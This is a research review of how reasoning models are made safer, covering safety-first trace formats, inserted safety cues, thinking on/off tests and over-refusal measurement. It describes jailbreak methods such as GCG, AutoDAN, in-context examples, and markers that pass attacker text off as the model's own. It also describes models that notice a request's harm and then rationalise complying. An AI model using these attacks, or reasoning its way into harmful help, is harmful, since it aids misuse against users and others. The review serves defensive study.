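# Safety-first reasoning formats and inserted safety cues in reasoning models

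## Reasoning traces, refusals and the places where a safety step can go

A reasoning model is a language model that writes an extended trace of thinking before it gives its final answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are the best-known early examples. The traces help a great deal with mathematics and programming, but they have not made the models reliably safe. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve reasoning models on two sets of harmful requests and found none that did well on both. Several research groups have since tried to fix this by controlling how the trace begins. Some train the model to open with an assessment of harm or a set sentence about safety. Others, without retraining the model, insert safety text into the trace as it runs or make the model skip the thinking.

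Most of these experiments use the same few small models. DeepSeek made them by training open Qwen and Llama models on text written by R1, a process called distillation. This report calls them R1-7B and R1-14B (built on Qwen) and R1-8B (built on Llama), where the number is the size in billions of parameters. They are convenient to test because anyone can download them and their safety training is weak. Because of that weak training, a method can look better on them than it would on a model that already refuses most harmful requests.

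### From request to trace to answer

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the text so far, and the software picks one. A reasoning model does this in two stages. A marker opens the thinking, the model writes trace tokens t₁, t₂ and so on until it writes a marker that closes the thinking, and then it writes the answer tokens a₁, a₂ and so on. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, write the probability of the whole output as a product. With the answer split into tokens as well, it reads:

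P(trace, answer | request) = ∏ᵢ P(tᵢ | request, t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) × ∏ⱼ P(aⱼ | request, trace, a₁ … aⱼ₋₁)

The left-hand product covers the trace and the right-hand one covers the answer. Each trace token depends on the request and on every trace token before it, and the answer depends on the request and the whole trace. Changing the first few tokens of the trace therefore changes the text that everything after them is conditioned on. Under the formula, this could have an effect of any size, including none, so experiments are needed to measure how often a different opening turns compliance into refusal.

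The same formula shows how the two families of methods differ. The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A trained format changes the weights to make safety text likely in the trace, so the model produces it by itself. An inserted cue leaves the weights unchanged and fixes some of the t's. If the cue fills the first k positions, the first k factors drop out of the product, because the model only chooses tokens from position k + 1 onward. The cue therefore appears even where the model would have given it a probability close to zero.

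Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *SAFEPATH*, built one method of each kind from a single sentence, "Let's think about safety first", which comes to eight tokens. In the trained version they fine-tuned the model on harmful requests and computed the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, on those eight tokens only:

loss = −∑ᵢ log P(sᵢ | request, s₁ … sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to 8

Here the s's are the tokens of the sentence. This loss does not train the model on what to write after the sentence. In the untrained version, the software inserts the sentence right after the marker that opens the thinking.

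A trained model can learn to write the safety sentence only for some requests, whereas an inserted cue goes into every trace unless separate software decides when to use it. Insertion also requires control over the trace, which is easy to get with downloaded weights. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) points out that most commercial providers do not offer this control and warns that offering it could help attackers. Defenders can insert a safety cue by fixing the opening tokens, a technique called prefilling, but attackers can use the same technique to insert a sentence that promises to help.

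### Where the safety text can go

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) introduced the idea of training a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. OpenAI first trained a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data. It then showed the model the relevant safety rules alongside each prompt and collected traces that referred to those rules. It deleted the rules from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the remaining prompts and traces, so the model had to recall the rules without seeing them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with a reward model that had access to the rules. In OpenAI's own tests, o1 did better than GPT-4o both at refusing jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals) and at answering harmless requests. OpenAI doesn't describe a set opening for the trace; other groups introduced the fixed formats.

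One option is to train the model on example traces that follow set steps, usually including a harm assessment. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) contains a typical template for generating these traces. For a harmful question, the writer of the trace must identify what is harmful about it, explain why the answer should be a refusal, and give the further reasoning that leads to the given answer. For a harmless question, the writer must explain why it is safe. Without the harmless questions, the model would be trained only on examples in which the assessment ends in a refusal.

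A lighter option is to train only an opening sentence, as Jeung and colleagues did, and leave the rest of the trace to the model. Both options rely on the answer being consistent with what the trace states about the request, but a model can write that a request is harmful and then fulfil it.

*Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* describes a simple mechanism for inserting a cue at the start of a reasoning trace or later. A program checks the most recent tokens of the trace and adds a prepared sentence when they match a trigger. If the trigger is the marker that opens the thinking, the cue comes first. If it is a word such as "wait" or "Hmm", the cue comes midway, when the model is already reconsidering. If it is the closing marker, the cue comes right before the answer.

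The remaining option is to remove the thinking. Jiang and colleagues did this in two ways. ZeroThink opens and closes the thinking at once, so the model answers after an empty trace. LessThink inserts one canned sentence to the effect that the request needs little thought. In terms of the formula, both are insertions in which the inserted text is the whole trace. Both risk losing whatever the trace would have contributed to solving a hard problem.

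Yang and colleagues combine an inserted cue with training. They insert a single artificial token at the start of the output and train the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model frozen.

### Two error rates

Two rates measure a model's errors in deciding whether to refuse. The harmful-compliance rate, also called attack success rate, harmful score or compliance rate, is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils. The over-refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, describe the two as "in tension". To see why, suppose a model receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and researchers then try two safety methods on it.

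| Invented case | Harmful requests fulfilled | Harmless requests refused | Right decisions out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 40 | 5 | 155 |
| With method A | 10 | 35 | 155 |
| With method B | 10 | 5 | 185 |
| Model that refuses everything | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Methods A and B both cut harmful compliance from 40% to 10%, so they would look the same in a paper that reported only this number. But method A refuses 30 more harmful requests and 30 more harmless ones, which means it has made the model more likely to refuse but no better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Someone who cares much more about harmful answers than about annoyed users might still want it. The bottom row is the limiting case, which *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) describes as perfectly harmless and completely useless.

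Real training can produce something close to method A. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) compares versions of Llama 2 7B, an older model without a reasoning trace, that were trained on different safety data. The version whose safety data contained only harmful examples fulfilled 0.2% of harmful jailbreaks but refused 54.4% of harmless prompts written to look like jailbreaks. Mixing in harmless examples raised the first figure only to 1.7% and cut the second to 1.6%. Ri and colleagues found that existing safety methods mostly behave like method A on newer reasoning models.

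Four test sets come up again and again:

- StrongReject has 313 requests in six categories that the major providers all forbid, and Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, chose ones with answers that a grader can check.
- BeaverTails, which Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, built from 16,851 provocative prompts, pairs each prompt with model answers that crowdworkers labelled for 14 kinds of harm.
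- WildJailbreak, from *WildTeaming at Scale*, wraps requests in tactics that real users tried in chat logs; its evaluation part has about 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 harmless lookalikes.
- XSTest has 250 safe questions that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast.

The names hide some differences in use. Souly and colleagues published a scorer along with their prompts, because they found that many supposedly successful jailbreaks produced useless answers. It gives

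score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1, and the other two are ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A model that agrees enthusiastically and then writes nonsense scores zero. Later papers often keep the prompts and change the scorer. Jiang and colleagues and Yang and colleagues both use versions of Llama Guard, a classifier from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. For reasoning models this is a sensible choice. Jiang and colleagues checked four automatic judges against human labels on 272 responses, and Llama Guard agreed 88.2% of the time, against 70.2% for a search for refusal phrases. Still, a StrongReject percentage in these papers is a share of flagged responses and cannot be set beside the original score.

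WildJailbreak is also a training set. Jeung and colleagues took their harmful training prompts from it, so a low harmful-compliance rate on WildJailbreak is weaker evidence of their trained model's safety than the same rate on prompts from other sources.

### Scoring the answer and scoring the trace

The harmful-compliance rate is normally measured on the answer alone. Ri and colleagues, for example, use a vote of four classifiers to decide whether the answer is a refusal, and do not label the trace this way. But a model can list methods of poisoning in its trace and then decline to help in its answer. If the trace is visible, as with DeepSeek-R1, the user gets the methods despite the refusal. The danger is smaller when the provider hides the trace, as OpenAI does with its o-series models, though the text may still end up in logs or pass to other software.

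Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, measured how far a model's reasoning trace and its answer can differ in safety. They ran fifteen reasoning models on about 41,000 prompts each. Two of the fifteen, Claude-Haiku-4.5 and Gemini-Flash-3, also graded every trace and answer, including their own, on twenty safety principles, from 1 (no real concern) to 5 (severe violation). The average trace was more harmful than the average answer for all fifteen models, but the gaps were tiny, ranging from 0.0017 points for Gemini-Flash-3 to 0.0278 for Gemini-Pro-3.1. Many of the prompts produced nothing objectionable at either stage, which keeps the averages close to 1.

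Li and colleagues call an output a leak when its trace gets a severe score (4 or more) on some principle and its answer does not, and an escape when the reverse is true. Depending on the model, leaks made up between 0.02% and 3.05% of outputs and escapes between 0.03% and 1.69%. Escapes were more common than leaks in six of the fifteen models. For the small R1 models that this field relies on, the trace does not seem less safe than the answer. On a separate set of about 2,000 prompts, the graders flagged 354 of R1-7B's traces and 360 of its answers. The headline finding therefore holds for averages, but it does not show that the danger is confined to the trace.

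Jiang and colleagues found much larger differences with openly harmful requests. They pooled StrongReject outputs from the R1 family and had Llama Guard judge the trace and answer separately. The trace was unsafe and the answer safe in 22.4% of cases, the reverse was true in 1.7%, and both were unsafe in 34.8%. Checking only the answers would therefore classify 36.5% of these outputs as unsafe, while counting a failure at either stage would raise that to 58.9%. On WildJailbreak the two kinds of mismatch were closer in frequency, at 8.1% and 6.5%.

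These figures also bear on whether intervening in the trace is likely to help. On StrongReject, an unsafe trace led to an unsafe answer about 61% of the time, and a safe trace did so about 4% of the time. This is consistent with safer traces producing safer answers, but doesn't prove it. A deceptive request may separately make both the trace and the answer unsafe, in which case making the trace safer would achieve little. Establishing cause and effect requires experiments that change the trace and measure the effect on the answer.

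Traces are also hard to score accurately. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, collected 5,000 outputs with separate safety labels for prompt, trace and answer. In one, Qwen3-8B outlines ways to get around a drug test in its trace and then refuses. They tested 18 guard models, which are classifiers like Llama Guard, and 14 judged traces less accurately than answers. The best model's F1 (a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed harm and false alarms) fell only slightly, from 86.1 to 84.3, while WildGuard's fell from 69.9 to 59.6.

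## Turning thinking off or cutting it short

A model with no reasoning trace cannot reason its way into a harmful answer, and software can remove the trace without any training. In February 2025, Jiang and colleagues measured how much this improves safety in six R1 models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They tested ZeroThink (an empty trace), LessThink (a one-sentence trace) and MoreThink (an extended trace). Under MoreThink, whenever the model writes the marker that closes its thinking, the software deletes the marker and can insert the word "Wait" in its place, so the model has to keep thinking. The model is allowed to stop thinking once the software has done this ten times or the trace has reached 10,000 tokens.

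### Less and more thinking on the R1 models

The table gives the percentage of outputs that Llama Guard flagged as unsafe. The first number in each cell is for StrongReject, and the second is for 250 jailbreak prompts from WildJailbreak.

| Model | Normal thinking | ZeroThink | LessThink | MoreThink |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-1.5B | 80.8 / 51.2 | 4.8 / 7.2 | 28.8 / 31.6 | 69.0 / 38.8 |
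| R1-7B | 63.6 / 50.4 | 0.3 / 10.8 | 5.8 / 36.0 | 57.8 / 48.0 |
| R1-8B | 53.4 / 51.2 | 0.3 / 3.2 | 1.9 / 29.2 | 38.7 / 48.0 |
| R1-14B | 57.2 / 45.2 | 0.3 / 2.4 | 0.6 / 18.8 | 26.8 / 42.4 |
| R1-32B | 49.5 / 42.8 | 0.3 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 7.6 | 23.6 / 41.2 |
| R1-70B | 44.7 / 32.8 | 0.3 / 1.2 | 0.3 / 5.2 | 13.1 / 26.4 |

ZeroThink cut failures on StrongReject to about one request in 300 for every model except the smallest. LessThink did nearly as well on StrongReject for models with at least 8B parameters, but it was much weaker against the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, especially on small models.

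Part of ZeroThink's gain comes from the scoring, because Llama Guard can only flag the answer when the trace is empty. The 22.4% of StrongReject outputs with an unsafe trace and a safe answer would count as safe under ZeroThink even if the answers did not improve. But the 36.5% with an unsafe answer is far above any figure in the ZeroThink column, so the answers must have become safer too.

Because a user who gets a refusal can ask again, Jiang and colleagues also drew five random outputs for each request on smaller sets of prompts, and measured the share of requests for which all five were safe. For R1-7B on StrongReject, ZeroThink raised this share from 15.0% to 96.7%. On WildJailbreak, it raised the share from 28.0% to 84.0%, so 16% of the jailbreak prompts still drew at least one unsafe output in five tries. MoreThink changed neither share.

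Surprisingly, both less thinking and more thinking make the model safer. Jiang and colleagues explain the two results separately. With no trace, the model can't write unsafe thoughts that lead to an unsafe answer, and it relies on what they call its "instinct" about safety. They suggest that a very long trace gives the model room to review and correct its reasoning. If both explanations are right, a trace of normal length is the least safe, because the model has enough room to reason its way into helping with a harmful request but not enough to catch the mistake.

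The evidence for the second explanation is weak. On StrongReject, MoreThink improved the 70B model by 31.6 points and the 7B model by 5.8, which is roughly what we would expect if larger models are better at spotting their own errors. But on WildJailbreak, four of the six models improved by between 1.6 and 3.2 points, which is four to eight prompts out of 250 and could easily be chance. So longer thinking helps mostly on undisguised requests.

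Jiang and colleagues ran these settings only on harmful requests and did not measure over-refusal.

### Models with a thinking switch

ZeroThink forces the R1 models to skip thinking, which their developer gave no official way to do. Alibaba's Qwen3 models are a fairer test because they have a built-in switch for it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three of them on 2,000 harmful WildJailbreak requests with thinking off and on, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers. Turning thinking on raised the share of harmful answers from 35.4% to 41.4% for the 8B model, from 32.3% to 35.6% for the 14B model and from 30.9% to 41.5% for the 32B model.

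Thinking made models of every size less safe, and the gap was largest, at 10.6 points, for the largest model. ZeroThink had a much larger effect on R1-32B, cutting its WildJailbreak figure by more than 40 points. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the requests. The near-perfect ZeroThink results seem to be specific to the R1 models, and a developer should not expect them from a model built to work with thinking on or off.

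Yang (2026), in *The Cost of Thinking*, compared the two modes on nine models, using 520 harmful instructions from the AdvBench test set and 400 from HarmBench. Yang attacked the models with four jailbreak methods. GCG appends an optimised string of near-nonsense to the request, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts with a genetic algorithm. ICA first shows the model an example of an assistant complying with a harmful request. Virtual Context uses special markers to pass off the attacker's text as the model's own. An output counted as harmful only if all three judge models classified it as harmful.

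Thinking raised the harmful-compliance rate in 64 of the 72 combinations of model, method and test set, lowered it in four and made no difference in four. For Qwen3-8B under GCG, for example, thinking raised the rate on HarmBench from 13.0% to 26.0%.

Some of these comparisons are weaker than they look:

- The two R1 models have no non-thinking mode, so Yang used other models in its place. R1-8B, for instance, stands against Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that Meta had trained for safety. The huge gaps here (39.0% against 0.2% under GCG on AdvBench) could come from that training and have nothing to do with thinking.
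- The comparison for DeepSeek's hosted service is also between two different models, V3 and R1. Without it and the two small R1 models, thinking raised the rate in 41 of 48 cases.
- For all four Qwen3 models, the AutoDAN figures on the two test sets match to within a tenth of a point, which looks like a copying error.
- The judges read the trace as well as the answer, so they had more text to object to when thinking was on.

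In one exception, thinking cut Qwen3-1.7B's rate under ICA on AdvBench from 75.6% to 55.2%. Still, 41 out of 48 is a clear pattern, and it matches what Mao and colleagues found with different prompts and a different judge.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the request. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B and Huawei's Pangu-Embedded-7B with thinking on and off. On plain AdvBench requests, thinking raised Qwen3-8B's rate of unsafe responses only from 1.0% to 2.7%. When the researchers wrapped the same requests in six well-known jailbreaks, thinking raised the rate from 24.4% to 48.0%. Pangu's rate rose from 0.2% to 25.0% on plain requests and from 15.7% to 57.9% under the jailbreaks.

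The last figure needs some care because the evaluation also counted 86.2% of Pangu's responses to those plain requests as refusals, so at least 11% were counted as both refusals and unsafe. These responses may have had unsafe text in the trace but a proper refusal in the answer.

Wang and colleagues also tried a two-sentence system prompt, an instruction the model receives before the user's message, describing the model as a safe assistant that refuses harmful requests. Under the jailbreaks, it cut Qwen3-8B's unsafe responses to 1.2% with thinking off and 9.2% with thinking on. Both rates are lower than the 24.4% from turning thinking off without the prompt. The effect is fragile, though. When the researchers added three example conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, the rate with thinking on rose back to 22.4%.

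### Traces that notice the harm and carry on

Thinking can make a model more compliant, and Mao and colleagues found that in most unsafe cases the model had noticed the risk before it complied. They call this failure self-jailbreak. They divided each trace into three stages: noticing the risk, analysing it and choosing a response. A judge model then checked whether the first stage had identified the risk. It had in nearly 80% of the unsafe cases that they analysed on WildJailbreak. For the full DeepSeek-R1, the figure was 93.7%.

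They then sorted the self-jailbreaks from five models by the reasoning involved. In more than 55% of its cases, each model concluded in its reasoning that adding a warning would be enough, and answered the request. In another 37% to 41%, the model found an innocent reading of the request, for example that the user might be a student. Muddled logic accounted for the remaining 2% to 5%.

Yang makes a similar claim on weaker evidence. About 80% of the harmful responses in that study contained a phrase from a list of refusal phrases, which Yang takes as a sign that the models knew the requests were harmful. But the list includes common expressions such as "is not" and "never", and a long trace on almost any subject would contain one of them. About a third of the harmful responses mentioned educational purposes, which is stronger evidence.

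Ri and colleagues tested whether rationalising passages affect the answer in four newer models (Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B). They had three other language models label each sentence of a trace as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance, or neutral, and looked for places where the trace swung between refusal and compliance. For each swing, they cut the trace just before it and just after it, generated 100 answers from each version, and compared how often the model refused.

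Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, contained a swing, a passage in which the model appeared to change its mind. Of those swings, 71% to 92% made no statistically significant difference to the answer. In most cases the model was already almost certain to refuse or to comply before the swing.

This makes it doubtful that every self-jailbreak happens the way its text suggests, but it doesn't rule the mechanism out. Ri and colleagues sampled from both harmful and harmless prompts, while Mao and colleagues looked only at outputs that had gone wrong, where real changes of decision may be more common. When a swing had a significant effect, it nearly always moved the answer in the direction the text indicated.

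### What happens to harmless requests

The comparisons so far provide almost no evidence about over-refusal. Wang and colleagues used XSTest, but they give a single refusal rate for its safe and unsafe questions together. Ri and colleagues at Princeton tested 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, most of which look suspicious. For each prompt, they generated 32 answers with thinking and 32 without, and recorded whether the majority in each set were refusals.

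Turning thinking on changed the majority outcome for 3% to 30% of prompts, depending on the model and prompt set. None of the four models got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning complied more often with both kinds of request, while GPT-OSS-20B refused both more often.

A majority vote hides changes in the refusal rate that are too small to change the majority. If a model refuses a prompt 5 times out of 32 without thinking and 14 times with it, it still complies most of the time, so the prompt counts as unchanged. Ri and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, counting any change in the refusal rate. The result was much the same, though Phi-4-Reasoning was a mild exception.

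Switching thinking off, then, mainly makes three of the four models more reluctant to answer, but it would make GPT-OSS-20B give more harmful answers. A developer can't assume that either mode is the safe one and has to measure both on the model in question.

The 30% ceiling is compatible with Jiang and colleagues' finding that ZeroThink moved R1-32B's result on StrongReject by 49 points. The four models in this comparison did not include the R1 models, which start with weaker safety training, and Jiang and colleagues also counted unsafe traces. The newer models would therefore be unlikely to move as far.

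Ri and colleagues also cut traces off after 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of their natural length and made the model answer at once. The trend matched the result of turning thinking on or off. Models generally complied more when more of the trace was kept, except GPT-OSS-20B, which refused more.

Most of the decision is in place early. To measure this, they took a trace cut at a given point, generated eight answers from it and computed

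V = 4q(1 − q)

where q is the share of the answers that are refusals. V is 1 if the answers split evenly and 0 if they all agree. With only the first 20% of the trace in place, the average V was already below 0.2 for every model. If every prompt were alike, a value of 0.2 would mean a split of about 95 to 5. Cutting a trace at that point saves a lot of computation but rarely changes whether the model refuses.

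Forcing the models to think past their natural stopping point changed little, whereas MoreThink had helped the R1 models. The two results are closer than they appear, because 2,000 of the 2,500 harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used came from WildJailbreak, where MoreThink also did little for most models. The methods also differ in that Ri and colleagues only blocked the closing marker, while MoreThink could add "Wait" to prompt the model to reconsider.

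### Settling the decision before the trace

If the outcome is mostly fixed by the first fifth of the trace, it may be fixed before the trace begins. Ri and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier on the model's internal activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. It was right 76% to 88% of the time, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The same kind of classifier did little better than guessing when given only the text of the first token, so the information is in the model's internal state rather than its opening word.

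Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making Before Chain-of-Thought Generation*, try to strengthen this early decision by training. They began with their own on/off comparison on WildJailbreak, in which R1-7B, R1-8B and R1-14B were very unsafe with thinking on and much safer with it off. They concluded that the models already have the ability to refuse and that thinking suppresses it. Their method, PreSafe, is meant to keep the caution of the non-thinking mode without giving up the trace. It works in four steps:

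1. Send a set of requests to a safe model, which can be the same reasoning model with thinking off, and record which ones it refuses.
2. Train a small classifier, based on the older language model BERT, to predict those refusals from the request alone. The classifier can then cheaply assign a refusal probability p′ to many more requests.
3. Attach a single extra layer to the reasoning model. This layer reads the model's internal representation of the request, before any trace exists, and outputs its own refusal probability p.
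4. Fine-tune the reasoning model so that p moves towards p′. At the same time, train it on examples in which it refuses harmful requests immediately and answers harmless ones with a full trace.

The loss combines the two goals:

loss = L_task + λ × L_align, with L_align = −[p′ log p + (1 − p′) log(1 − p)], averaged over requests

L_task is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the example outputs, and λ sets how much the early decision counts. Because p depends on the reasoning model's representations, lowering L_align changes the model's weights as well as the extra layer. After training, Chen and colleagues remove the classifier and the extra layer, so the finished model takes no more compute to run than before.

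The resulting model tends to refuse harmful requests without writing a trace, and it thinks as usual about everything else. This is close to applying ZeroThink by itself, only where it is needed. R1-7B and R1-8B kept roughly their original scores on three tests of mathematics and science.

Chen and colleagues trained six models on about 5,000 harmful and 3,000 harmless requests. Before training, the models' rates of harmful compliance ranged from 26.0% to 67.0% on StrongReject and from 51.2% to 64.4% on the 250 WildJailbreak prompts. After training, they ranged from 2.9% to 7.1% on StrongReject and from 14.0% to 24.8% on WildJailbreak. These are large improvements, but GPT-5 wrote the training requests to cover many styles of attack, so the models had already seen jailbreaks in training.

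They also retrained R1-7B with λ set to zero to test whether the early decision signal had any effect beyond that of the example refusals.

| R1-7B | StrongReject | WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 66.0% | 64.4% |
| Fine-tuning on examples only (λ = 0) | 11.2% | 53.6% |
| Full PreSafe | 5.4% | 18.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning brought most of the gain on plain requests but did little on jailbreaks, where the improvement came mostly from the extra signal. This is the paper's best evidence that training the representation of the request helps beyond teaching the model to write refusals. Training the model to imitate the non-thinking mode token by token, without the classifier, also brought only limited gains.

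The over-refusal results are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues sampled 500 harmless requests from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. After PreSafe, R1-7B's refusal rate on these rose from 4.0% to 11.4%, while Qwen3-8B's fell slightly, from 11.8% to 10.8%. Qwen3-8B's baseline looks too high, because Ri and colleagues found that the model refused only 6.0% of harmless prompts, even though theirs were mostly chosen to provoke refusals. Chen and colleagues' judge may have counted some ordinary answers as refusals.

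If the figure for R1-7B is accurate, it is a serious drawback, since a model that refuses one everyday request in nine would annoy most users. Everyday instructions are also easier for a method that decides from the request alone than harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. A model that refuses at once has no reasoning trace in which to work out that such a question is harmless.

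## Training a harm assessment into the reasoning trace

A model can also keep its trace and begin it with an assessment of whether the request is harmful. Yeonjun In's group at KAIST in South Korea trained models to do this and published the method twice, as R1-Act in August 2025 and as AltTrain in April 2026. Both papers start from the observation that the R1 models fulfil most harmful requests even though they can identify them as harmful.

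### Recognising harm and complying anyway

In, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *R1-ACT*, took 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests from WildJailbreak and tested R1-7B, R1-8B and two ordinary chat models of similar size. They asked each model directly whether the request was harmful, yes or no. They also used a finer probe. They opened the model's trace with a prepared text ending in "Among benign and harmful, I think this instruction is", and read off the model's raw scores z for the two words that could come next:

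p(harmful) = exp(z_harmful) / (exp(z_harmful) + exp(z_benign))

They used these probabilities to compute the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request gets a higher p than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

The R1 models did about as well as the chat models on both tests. In, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models*, repeated the probe on seven reasoning models and six chat models. This time the harmful requests came from StrongReject and from JBB-Behaviors, a set of 100 plain harmful requests, and the harmless ones from XSTest. They describe both groups as nearly perfect at detecting harm, but only the reasoning models went on to give harmful answers at a high rate. (Their list of model versions enters the same 7B chat model under three different sizes, so either the list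 has copying errors or there were fewer than six chat models.)

The probe is weaker evidence than it seems because it inserts the question into the trace, where the question might never appear if an R1 model were reasoning without the probe. The AUC also measures only ranking. A model that gave every harmful request a 30% chance of being harmful and every harmless request a 10% chance would have a perfect AUC of 1, even though it would classify all of them as benign.

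The R1-Act paper proposes that the models have the safety knowledge but fail to activate it while they reason. If so, asking them for a judgement should help. When In and colleagues added a short instruction before each request, asking the model to determine whether the request was harmful or benign before responding, harmful compliance fell. Averaged over StrongReject and WildJailbreak, the rate went from 82.7% to 51.0% for R1-8B and from 80.2% to 54.6% for R1-7B.

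That is a large effect for two sentences of prompting, but both models still fulfilled more than half of the harmful requests. The test also didn't measure over-refusal, so the prompt may have made the models more cautious about all requests, including harmless ones.

With the prompt, R1-7B's average over four reasoning tests dropped from 72.6 to 68.3. Nearly all of the drop came from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with only 30 questions, where the model went from 13 right answers to 8. But the same prompt took another version of R1-7B from 5 right answers to 14. That version had been fine-tuned on SafeChain, a set of 40,000 R1 traces and answers that Jiang and colleagues had filtered with a guard model. A question about harm is unlikely to nearly triple a model's ability at competition mathematics. One AIME question moves the four-test average by 0.8 points, so differences of two or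 three points in that average mean little.

### Building the training examples

By 2026 the explanation had shifted from inactive knowledge to the order of the steps in the trace. R1 traces begin by restating the problem and then solve it. When In and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check 1,000 traces, they found the restatement in the opening section of 985. The R1 models learned this pattern largely from mathematics and programming, and they argue that the models therefore treat a harmful request as one more problem to solve. AltTrain inserts a harm assessment between the two steps and makes the rest of the trace depend on it.

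One example in the 2026 paper uses a request for a blog post arguing that the world would be better if everyone over fifty were killed. The researchers assemble its trace from three pieces:

1. **Problem understanding.** They keep the first sentence of the trace that R1 wrote for this request, which begins "Okay, so I need to write a blog post", and throw the rest away.
2. **Harm assessment.** They ask GPT-4o to judge the request and give its reason in one sentence starting with "I think this instruction is". Here it wrote that the request is extremely harmful because it promotes genocide and dehumanises much of the population.
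3. **Conditional reasoning.** They add a fixed sentence, "Therefore, no further consideration is necessary for this instruction", and close the thinking.

The harmful example ends there, without an answer. Training includes no written refusals, but the model still produces one in the published outputs ("I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that instruction").

A harmless example starts the same way. Suppose the user asks where to buy something to weed a garden (a question from XSTest, used here only as an illustration and not part of the training data). The first sentence of R1's trace restates the question, and GPT-4o's sentence explains why it is not harmful. The rest of R1's trace then follows in full, along with its answer. The model therefore learns to stop reasoning soon after "harmful" and to reason as usual after "not harmful".

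The training set has about 900 harmful and 100 harmless requests, drawn at random from SafeChain. An average example is 167 tokens long, of which 24 are problem understanding, 29 are harm assessment and 114 are conditional reasoning. Examples in the R1-Act version averaged 171 tokens. Training an 8B model takes about 60 minutes on one A6000 GPU, or 90 minutes according to the earlier paper. The researchers save memory by training small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

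The two papers are not independent tests. On all four R1 models the papers share, the R1-Act and AltTrain versions have identical scores, to the decimal, on every reasoning test, and their sample outputs are also the same. The later paper seems to evaluate the same trained models, or at least reuse their reasoning results, while adding more attacks and base models and using a different judge of harm.

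### Results against SafeChain and STAR-1

SafeChain is a natural comparison for AltTrain, which draws its requests from SafeChain. SafeChain's traces keep R1's usual order of steps, so training on them should help little if that order is the problem.

The stronger competitor is *STAR-1*, a set of 1,000 examples that Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) built by adapting OpenAI's deliberative alignment. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed near-duplicates, which left 40,961. They wrote a safety policy for each of eight categories of harm and gave DeepSeek-R1 every request with the policy for its category, so that it would reason from the rules in its trace. GPT-4o scored each result out of 10 on safety, adherence to the relevant rules and sound reasoning, and 2,368 examples got full marks on all three.

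To get from there to 1,000 without losing variety, they gave each example x a discard score:

P(x) = (share of examples from x's source) × (share in x's category)

The score is zero unless both shares are at least average. They removed the example with the highest score, recomputed, and repeated.

The filtering seems to improve safety. R1-7B gave safe responses to 93.3% of harmful requests after training on the final set, 83.9% after training on 1,000 examples with lower scores, and 70.6% after training on all 40,000 SafeChain examples. Training an 8B model took 45 minutes on eight graphics cards.

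The table gives In and colleagues' results for plain harmful requests. "Harmless refused" is the over-refusal rate on the 250 safe XSTest questions, and "reasoning" is the average of three mathematics tests and one programming test. The last column is calculated from the others, as in the invented example near the start of this report, and gives the number of right decisions a model would make on 100 StrongReject requests and 100 safe XSTest questions.

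| Model and training | JBB fulfilled (%) | StrongReject fulfilled (%) | Harmless refused (%) | Reasoning | Right out of 200 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-7B, untrained | 78 | 73.5 | 0 | 72.6 | 127 |
| R1-7B, SafeChain 40K | 71 | 71.6 | 0.8 | 62.0 | 128 |
| R1-7B, STAR-1 | 9 | 9.0 | 30.0 | 71.2 | 161 |
| R1-7B, AltTrain | 10 | 6.4 | 31.6 | 69.5 | 162 |
| R1-8B, untrained | 74 | 78.0 | 0.4 | 58.1 | 122 |
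| R1-8B, SafeChain 40K | 76 | 70.6 | 0.4 | 56.7 | 129 |
| R1-8B, STAR-1 | 12 | 6.7 | 21.2 | 56.0 | 172 |
| R1-8B, AltTrain | 0 | 1.0 | 14.0 | 59.8 | 185 |
| R1-32B, untrained | 73 | 81.2 | 0 | 76.0 | 119 |
| R1-32B, SafeChain 40K | 76 | 78.9 | 0.4 | 79.2 | 121 |
| R1-32B, STAR-1 | 11.6 | 7.2 | 9.6 | 79.5 | 183 |
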